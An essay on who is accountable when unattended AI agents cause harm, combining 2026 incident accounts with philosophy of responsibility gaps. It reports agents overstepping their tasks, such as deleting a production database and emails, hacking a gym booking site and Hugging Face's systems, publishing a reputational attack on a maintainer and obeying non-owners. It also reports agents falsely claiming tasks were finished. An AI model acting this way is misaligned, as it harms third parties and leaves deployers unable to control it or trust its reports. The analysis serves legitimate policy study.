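# Who answers for AI agents that run while their deployers are away

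## Leaving an agent to run on its own

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans, uses tools such as a web browser or an email account, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The person or organisation that configures the agent and sets it running is its deployer, though many writers say "operator" or "owner". Deployers often leave an agent running overnight, and sometimes they find in the morning that it has caused harm nobody ordered. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes waking up, checking on Lobstar Wilde, his agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and a Twitter account, and finding that it had shown no activity for more than six hours and had lost the $450,000.

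That money came out of the agent's own wallet. Other unattended agents have harmed strangers, who need to know whom to approach. The answer depends on how the agent worked, who else was involved, and in what sense the deployer was away.

### How an agent keeps going

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two differences between agents and earlier systems. Agents act directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user. Agents can also adapt to instructions that leave out many details, which traditional software cannot do.

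An agent runs in a loop. The agent software sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request to use one of the tools, such as opening a page or running a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer, the software reaches a limit, or a person interrupts. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a trace of roughly 4,300 sessions from their own daily work with the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. It contains about 350,000 model steps and 430,000 tool calls, or about 80 steps and 100 tool calls per session.

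A loop like this ends when the task does, but scheduled wake-ups keep an agent going after that. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that spread quickly in early 2026, has a "heartbeat" feature that restarts the model at intervals and gives it a file of standing instructions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the lines that Moltbook, a discussion forum for agents, asks its members to add to that file. If four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent is to fetch a page from Moltbook's website, follow the instructions on it, and note the time in its memory. Whoever controls that page can give new orders to every agent that fetches it while the deployers are asleep. Li recounts in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that, within days of Moltbook's launch, the security firm Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone alter the posts that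 agents were reading and acting on.

An empty instruction file can cause trouble too. In Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, a user describes an agent that was reading and editing files and running commands in the middle of the night. The heartbeat file held only a template comment, but a second file told the agent to look for tasks proactively, so the model, with no assigned task, generated its own.

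A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent saves notes to files and reads them back later. Its software also shortens the record by replacing older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can omit important details. Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to seek approval before acting on her inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that the agent lost this instruction during compaction and began deleting her emails.

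Some agents also rewrite their own standing instructions. Lobstar Wilde kept a description of its character in a file called SOUL.md and added to the file from whatever it read. After reading Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, a book about squandering surplus wealth, it began sending a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens at a time to people who begged in its Twitter replies. A deployer who wrote the first version of such a file may not know what the current version contains.

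Finally, an agent can pass parts of a job to other agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes systems in which a person gives a task to an orchestrating agent, which divides it among teams of sub-agents. The deployer chose the orchestrator but may know nothing about the sub-agents.

### How long agents run unwatched

The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the model starts work to when it stops, lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The growth has been in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover interactive sessions with a single coding product, so they provide little information about agents that start on a timer.

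More recent figures from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) point to much heavier use. By June 2026, the top one per cent of Codex users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day across several agents running in parallel, which is more than any one person could watch. By May 2026, about a quarter of individual customers had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than eight hours, though an agent may finish such a task much faster.

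A single run can last through the night. *51 Days of Autonomous AI*, yurukusa's log covering January and February 2026, records 3,580 Claude Code sessions totaling 142.3 hours, an average of under two and a half minutes per session. But the longest session lasted 22.6 hours, from one evening through the next morning, and the user was present for only parts of it.

Users also stop checking individual steps as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, and people with fewer than 50 sessions switch this off entirely about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That may well be right for someone at a desk, but a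 deployer who is asleep can't monitor or step in, and companies now sell agents for that use. *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) lists nine always-on products, including OpenClaw, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Some of the nine can spend money.

### Who is involved, and what each can see and stop

A small Australian case involves every party in the chain. A man identified only as Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude model, to get him into a busy gym class. The agent found and exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. Anthropic was the model provider, the company that hosts the model. OpenClaw's programmers were the agent's developers, and Andrew was the deployer. The booking service was the platform on which the agent acted. The third parties were the gym and anyone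 who lost a place in the class.

A model provider receives every request that an agent sends to its model, but often cannot connect them. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from outside customers' agents belong to the same session, or determine whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through. With Claude Code, its own product, it can follow a job from start to finish. A provider can refuse requests or close an account, but there is no provider to do so if the deployer has downloaded an open model and runs it at home.

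Developers set the defaults, including whether the agent asks before it acts, and they can publish a corrected version. When the software runs on the deployer's machine, as OpenClaw does, its developer usually cannot see a particular run or stop it.

The deployer chooses the goal, the tools, the passwords and the budget, and is best placed to read the log and shut the agent down. But the deployer's control can still fail. Yue repeatedly told her agent to stop, with no effect, and had to end the program on the Mac mini that hosted it, which would have been hard if she had been on a flight. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) records that Instinct, a personal assistant in private testing, continued to access inboxes after users had revoked its access.

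"Platform" can mean the cloud service on which an agent runs or the site on which it acts, and the two can observe very different things. In May 2026 someone using the name JertLinc gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services account and told it to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise internet engineering. The agent rented five large servers, then duplicated the whole setup several times. The deployer noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. As InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains, Amazon's activity log records a new server within minutes, but its budget alerts depend on billing data that can lag by 24 hours. Amazon therefore had a record of the servers almost at once, but the deployer had set no alert on the activity log.

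DN42's members knew about the agent from the start because it had introduced itself in a public post. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces a discussion from that same morning in which members were already worrying about the scan. They could turn the agent away, and eventually banned it, but they could not switch off its servers. The deployer did that after about 24 hours.

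An injured third party usually sees the least of what an agent is doing. In September 2026 Meta's Muse agent handled the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto. It agreed a price with a buyer called Usman, sent him Robb's home address and, when he arrived with his wife and daughter, told him that Robb was there. Usman waited 20 minutes. He believed throughout that he was writing to Robb, who knew nothing of the sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. People in Usman's position can complain or walk away, but they may not realise that an agent is involved. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, treats this invisibility as one obstacle to holding anyone liable. Another is the "many hands" problem, in which many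 people have contributed to a system and it is hard to prove that any one of them caused the harm.

### Four kinds of absence

An inattentive deployer, such as Robb, can be reached but is not watching the agent. Robb could presumably have answered a question from Muse at any point during the sale, but he says he received no notice of it. A message that requires a reply might be enough to fix this.

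A deployer may be unreachable because they are asleep, on a flight or in hospital. Others may then know whose agent it is but be unable to get an instruction from the deployer in time. Meanwhile, other people can still give the agent instructions. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include agents that complied with people who were not their owners, and agents that misrepresented who owned them or what authority they had.

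The people affected by an agent cannot identify an anonymous deployer, even one who is watching it closely. A software engineer was in this position when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on him after he rejected its code, an episode mentioned in *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). Anonymity is often partial. The DN42 hobbyists had only a username for the person behind the agent that visited their network, while Amazon had a payment card. Chan and colleagues point out that many online services already verify their users, but that some can trace an action only to a pseudonym.

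In the last kind of case, there is no deployer left, because the person has died, the company has dissolved or everyone has forgotten the agent. Computers and model access cost money, so such an agent will normally stop soon after the payments do, though one with an income might not. Lobstar Wilde's activity generated trading fees that went back into its wallet, and its owner called the arrangement self-sustaining. He was still there to check on it, but an agent that could pay its own hosting bills from such a wallet could keep running without an owner.

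### Four questions and some legal terms

When an unattended agent does harm, people ask who is to blame, who must pay, who can be found and who can stop the agent. These questions may have different answers, though people often expect one name to answer them all. In the keyboard sale, Usman could easily find Robb because Muse had given him the address. It is much less clear whether Robb is to blame for messages he never saw, and Meta, which ran the service, may have been as able as he was to stop them.

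In law, a crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Most tort claims against deployers would probably rest on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove both that failure and the harm it caused. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed, as employers do for their employees. Somebody can therefore owe money without deserving blame. A person who is plainly at fault may also have too few assets to pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

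Much of the disagreement about agents is only about who should pay for the harm they cause. Li, an actuary, considers it settled that agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Interface argues that liability should move towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control over them, much as British law moves it away from the occupant of a self-driving car. Neither view helps a victim find out who the owner or developer is, or helps a platform decide whether to cut the agent off immediately.

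Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an agent does harm and no one, it seems, can fairly be blamed, made to pay or called on to explain. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn and whose behaviour their makers and operators can no longer predict.

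## What unattended agents have done

News reports about misbehaving agents rarely include who started the agent or what its instructions were. A few incidents from 2026 are better documented because the people and companies affected published their own accounts.

### MJ Rathbun

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Volunteers maintain it, and it gets around 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, in response to a request marked as a good first task. Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji typical of OpenClaw agents. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who volunteers on the project, closed the proposal because the project's policy calls for human involvement.

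The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post ran to about 1,100 words, accused him of prejudice and got some facts wrong. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He already knew he was dealing with an agent, so he did not fear that an unhinged person was after him, and he drafted a reply the same day. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

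At first nobody knew whether a person had ordered the attack. With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh extracted the account's activity from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that 59-hour stretch. Nobody could have directed it the whole time, but as Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, the attack took up only an hour or two, and someone could have been directing the agent for part of the run.

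The deployer then came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so no single provider saw everything the agent did. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, to schedule its own reminders to check for replies, and to keep a blog, which they could read instead of receiving messages. Their other messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, they told it "you should act more professional".

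If this account is accurate, the agent could reach its deployer throughout and brought them at least some of its disputes, which they left it to handle alone. A message that requires a reply might have prevented the trouble over Matt Robb's keyboard, but it would have helped little with a deployer who routinely refused to decide.

The deployer also published the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. It addresses the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its "Only Real Rule" forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, then adds "Everything else is fair game". The file contains no instructions to be malicious, and Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. However, the file also invites the agent to rewrite it, and the deployer does not know when the lines about standing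 firm and free speech appeared. The deployer may have written a combative file, or the agent, which spent some of its early days reading Moltbook, may have made a milder one combative over time.

Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own at 75%, which covers both versions of how the file came about. He lists the evidence in his last post on the affair on The Shamblog. The agent researched and wrote faster than a person could have, in a style quite unlike the deployer's. It posted an apology later in the same 59 hours but left the attack online, which suggests that nobody was supervising. He gives 20% to the possibility that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, since the deployer is anonymous, could have invented the file, and has released no logs. He gives the remaining 5% to a human posing as an AI, which was common at the time. 404 Media had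 found a huge amount of human activity on Moltbook that passed for the work of agents. The 75% estimate seems reasonable, mainly because the GitHub log and the posts themselves support it, though nobody has verified the deployer's story.

The exact scenario matters a great deal for blame. Someone who ordered the attack would be an ordinary harasser with a new tool, while someone who left a combative agent alone with a blog may only have been careless. Shambaugh thinks the scenario matters little to everyone else, because either way personal harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right as far as warning future targets goes.

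The deployer's conduct after the attack is easier to judge, because it doesn't depend on these odds. They learned of the bad reception from the agent, yet it kept running for six days after the attack, and they have not explained why. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to stop it. Meanwhile, a comment from the agent's account had argued that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. The reverse seems true for a deployer, who can write the restraint into the instructions before leaving. The comment also said the agent had deployed itself, and The Shamblog advises against giving the comment much weight.

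The deployer admitted to running the agent and apologized conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. He had found some clues to the deployer's location but chose not to publish them. He told Weiss that he would have to subpoena GitHub, then the email provider, and perhaps others to get a name. He does not consider the post libellous, so he might have little to sue over, and the deployer may owe him nothing.

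He contrasts this with another wrong he suffered the same week. The news site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article that included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, the site withdrew the article, and readers made clear in more than 1,300 comments that they knew who to be unhappy with.

### Deleted data at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's inbox

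PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run their businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent then deleted the live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

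The task concerned only the test setup, but the agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, that the AI Incident Database describes as broadly scoped. The token therefore allowed the agent to go beyond its assignment. None of the published accounts records whether anyone was watching the screen. Someone may well have been, since it was a Friday afternoon. But a person can hardly read, understand and stop a command within nine seconds, so a narrower token would have protected PocketOS better than a more attentive employee.

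Jer Crane, the founder, put most of the blame on his suppliers. In his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he wrote that "systemic failures" at two heavily marketed vendors made the loss inevitable. Programmers on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system were less sympathetic, and one asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups. Both criticisms could be correct, since Railway could have asked for confirmation and PocketOS could have kept a copy elsewhere.

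*Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and stopped some of PocketOS's customers from operating. Crane and Railway both said they had recovered the data, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The rental companies had not chosen the agent, the token or the backup arrangements, and none of the accounts mentions compensating them.

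Summer Yue was the only person to lose anything when her OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails. It had worked well enough on a test inbox for weeks to gain her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Then she connected it to her real inbox, where it lost her instruction to ask first. Yue was awake and paying attention, but "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a 23 February post reproduced in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It is unclear how much she lost. She described an agent racing through her inbox, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails.

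Both agents produced something like an admission afterwards. Yue's agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again. When Crane's staff asked the Cursor agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had violated, which Crane called a confession. One of the FreeBSD programmers objected that a model that predicts text cannot confess to anything. Either way, the list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it on request after the event. An agent also loses nothing by apologising, and the apology does not repair the damage.

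### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some of their safeguards switched off, when agents in the test broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has its own security team, but it learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the activity, and its staff contained it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. The company did not know which model the agent used or who had deployed it.

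The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, which it did not yet have reason to connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

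OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its president, Greg Brockman, offered reporters the broader explanation that models have become so capable in so many ways that one can lose track of any single ability (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought it reasonable to expect constant monitoring, which he called "101 of agent monitoring".

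OpenAI was the deployer, the developer and the model provider, so responsibility did not have to be divided among companies, as it usually does. The victim still could not tell whose agents were involved until both sides compared records. A deployer with no security team might never have linked its agents to the incident.

OpenAI has accepted responsibility only in a limited sense. OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the cause, thanked Hugging Face for its help and promised an investigation, but did not mention liability or compensation. Its staff repeatedly described the agents' actions as behaviour the company "did not intend". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own makes OpenAI look less to blame. He said, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." His objection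 is fair, though deciding to switch off safeguards inside a closed test is very different from deciding to attack another company.

Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But he also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences, and for the full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). Four days later, Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026) thought Delangue was hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court (*Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

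OpenAI used about 3 million hours of processor time on its own investigation. Experts who spoke to Forlini (2026) for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million. None of that spending compensates Hugging Face, and some of it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than Hugging Face, filed the first lawsuit over the break-in. It sued in California on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The suit alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the unauthorised access knowingly or through wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asks for an injunction to prevent further intrusions, so a victory would not in itself bring Hugging Face any money. OpenAI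 calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Alabama's attorney general has also opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company.

### Agents with owners and strangers

In these incidents the agents were working for one deployer. *Agents of Chaos* examined what happens when other people can give an agent orders too. The agents ran in a live laboratory environment with lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to make them fail.

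In one case, an agent disabled its owner's email setup without the owner's knowledge to protect a secret that someone else had asked it to keep. The study lists four parties who might be at fault but doesn't settle the question: the person who made the request, the owner who had not restricted who could give the agent orders, the developers who had given it very broad powers, and the provider that had trained a model that escalated in this way. The case makes it hard to assume that an agent is following its deployer's instructions, even when everyone knows who the deployer is.

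In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. This is a particular problem for absent deployers, many of whom rely on the agent's own reports. MJ Rathbun's deployer followed the agent's work largely by reading its blog.

### How often agents cause harm

These cases do not show how often unattended agents do harm. Shambaugh, Crane and Yue all told their own stories, which spread because they were startling. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 10 million for Yue's. Someone whose agent quietly spoils a spreadsheet has little reason to write about it and would find few readers. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on published reports, so it has the same bias. Calculating a rate of incidents would also require the total number of agents running unattended, which nobody knows.

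Some harm also escapes notice. Shambaugh thinks he "totally got lucky", because MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent and its writing didn't sound human. Another target might have blamed a person. When the AI companies searched their own records, OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic found three unrelated incidents. Lotz writes that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. That figure counts possible cases, so it is little guide to how many of them harmed anyone. Some harm is also wrongly attributed to agents, because people can pose as agents or blame an agent for something they did themselves.

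*Agents of Chaos* does not give a rate either. Its participants were partly trying to provoke failures, and its authors picked eleven cases to represent what they saw. The study is good evidence that such failures can happen with realistic tools, but it reveals little about ordinary use.

The same selection also skews the evidence on accountability. Deployers who write about their own losses have identified themselves, so a collection of their stories makes deployers in general look easier to find than they are.

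### The cases compared

The table also includes three incidents described earlier: the $450,000 that Lobstar Wilde lost, the server bill from the DN42 scan and the sale of Robb's keyboard. Four of the seven deployers lost their own money or data. At least four of the incidents harmed outsiders, and none of the published accounts mentions a payment to any of them.

| Case | Deployer's absence | Harm | Who could be found | Who bore the cost |
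|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Inattentive by choice, and anonymous | Published attack on a volunteer | The agent's account; the deployer came forward without a name | Shambaugh, in time and privacy |
| PocketOS | Possibly present, but with nine seconds to react | Deleted database, later recovered; over 30 hours of disruption | The deployer and all its suppliers | PocketOS and its rental-company customers |
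| Summer Yue's inbox | Watching by phone, unable to stop the agent remotely | Deletion of emails, extent unclear | Yue, who was also the victim | Yue |
| Hugging Face | Inattentive; staff let the test continue after an alert | Break-in to live systems and private data | OpenAI, eight days after the intrusion ended | Hugging Face for its own response; OpenAI for its investigation. The $100 million request was open at the end of July |
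| Lobstar Wilde | Asleep | Loss of $450,000 from the agent's wallet | The owner | The owner |
| DN42 scan | Inattentive for a day, and anonymous to the network | Large server bill; alarm among the network's members | A username; Amazon also had a payment card | The deployer paid $1,894, and Amazon waived the rest |
| Keyboard sale | Inattentive | Disclosure of a home address; a wasted journey | Robb, at the address the agent gave out | Robb in privacy, the buyer in time |

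## Blame and criminal guilt when no human intended the act

OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face, and MJ Rathbun's deployer denies wanting the attack on Scott Shambaugh. People can deserve blame for harm they did not want, as careless drivers do. But philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine does something nobody could have predicted. Criminal law is stricter, because most serious crimes require proof of what the defendant intended, knew or consciously risked.

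### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), counts a person as responsible for an action if they should be able to explain it when asked, or if others can fairly resent or praise them for it. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
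2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing what it will do. Operators who follow the manual have control and accept responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to what it encounters, and it learns partly by making mistakes.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
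5. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what it does. Society must stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

Matthias thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic. In one of his examples, a robot pet modelled on Sony's AIBO experiments with its gait, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it.

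Today's agents learn differently from the machines Matthias had in mind, because the model inside an agent usually stays the same while the agent works. But the agent's notes and instruction files can change, as Lobstar Wilde's did after it read Bataille, and even an unchanging model can surprise the company that trained it. So Matthias's claim that nobody can predict particular actions still holds for most agents.

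He also foresaw that an autonomous agent would act "outside the observation horizon of its creator", who might learn of a fault too late to intervene. Requiring a person to check every step would defeat the purpose of some machines, such as a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. It would also defeat the purpose of an agent that works overnight, because the deployer would have to stay awake to check it.

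However, critics of the argument can reply that someone watching an agent can often stop it, even if they can't predict what it will do. A deployer who goes to bed chooses to give up that control. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars rover by radio and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He does not blame the technician, because the signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The technician could not avoid that delay, but most deployers could have run the agent during the day, when they could watch it.

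### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He doubts that the programmers are to blame if they were not negligent. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the more blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

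The commanding officer is a more likely candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that the same might be true of an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" meant only "hard to predict". But once a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices. The machine can't take the blame either, because punishing it would require it to suffer in a way that people could find morally compelling.

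Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that deploying the weapons would be unethical, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

This argument is hard to extend to an agent that handles email. Sparrow says that what it means for a machine to really choose must remain "somewhat mysterious". Unless today's agents choose in that sense, their deployers are in the position of the artillery officer. The comparison with child soldiers is also a stronger case for blaming the commander than Sparrow allows. Recruiting children under fifteen is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, whatever the children go on to do. A court can therefore convict an adult for recruiting them without settling who is responsible for each death.

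### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. In a culpability gap, the problem Matthias described, something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The paper's example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car that no single person could have predicted or prevented. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis she does not understand. A public accountability gap is the same problem between officials and citizens, and can arise when a private contractor will not disclose how its software allocates welfare benefits. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or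 lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

An absent deployer may be in one of these gaps but not the others. Jer Crane of PocketOS could tell his customers which access token the agent had used, but he had only the agent's own statement to explain why it had acted. The deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun left it to handle its own disputes, which is a good example of the active responsibility gap. The problem was that the deployer had stopped supervising, and it would have existed even with a much more predictable agent.

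Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that the "many hands" problem created culpability gaps in companies and bureaucracies long before machines could learn. They worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care.

### Blaming the decision to leave

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. People still blame him, because he chose to drink and drive when he could have known the danger. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame for something a person could not control back to an earlier choice the person could control. On this view, a deployer who slept while an agent caused harm is to blame if they chose to leave it running and could have foreseen what might happen.

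A drunk driver can be to blame without foreseeing which child he will hit. So the fact that nobody could predict an agent's particular actions does not settle whether anyone is to blame for them. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer of a learning elevator might be to blame for selling it without advertising its dangers. He calls that "a different point", but it is the main point for a deployer who is deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight. Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, such as the share of elevators that will work well, because they do not guarantee against errors. But most drunk drivers probably get home safely, so a drunk driver also has only a statistical prediction of harm, and he can still be blamed for driving.

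Tracing works well when the agent's task and permissions make a certain kind of harm likely. The person behind the DN42 scan gave an agent full access to a cloud account, which carries an obvious risk of a large bill. Someone who gives an agent a blog, a combative character and orders to handle its own disputes should expect it to publish something nasty eventually. They can be blamed for the 1,100-word post about Scott Shambaugh without having foreseen that particular post.

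Tracing works less well for Andrew, the Australian whose agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system. Few people who ask for a place in a class would think of hacking. Andrew could perhaps have foreseen that the agent would do something improper to get him in, but a description that vague would apply to everyone who starts an agent, and a very precise one would apply to nobody. Tracing requires a description somewhere in between, and the drunk-driver case offers little help in choosing one because everyone already knows what drunk drivers do. Knowledge about agents is growing quickly, so the same request will be harder to excuse next year.

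Drunk driving also differs from leaving an agent to run overnight because it is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. Running an agent overnight is ordinary behaviour that companies encourage in their advertising. Tracing can carry forward only as much blame as the earlier choice deserves. If a deployer's one lapse was granting a slightly too broad permission, and the agent used it to wipe out a company's records, the deployer deserves some blame, but far less than one might expect from the size of the loss.

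How much blame there is to trace also depends on why the deployer is absent. A deployer who is rushed to hospital did not choose to leave, though they may be to blame for starting an agent that only they could stop. A deployer who has forgotten an agent never decided to leave it running, and the closest they came to a choice was failing to give it an end date. If the deployer is anonymous, tracing can establish that somebody is to blame without revealing who.

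### Is there a gap at all?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman separates people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept that they do but see no great cause for concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call people "deflationists" if they think the gap is neither new nor a problem.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. People may hold someone responsible by seeing an action as a sign of that person's character, asking for an explanation, or demanding amends, and these responses do not all require the same degree of control. Usman, who travelled with his family to buy a keyboard, can reasonably ask Matt Robb for an explanation and an apology even though Robb never saw the messages. That may be most of what Usman wants, but it would be less satisfying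 if the harm were grave, because an apology does not settle whether anyone deserves punishment.

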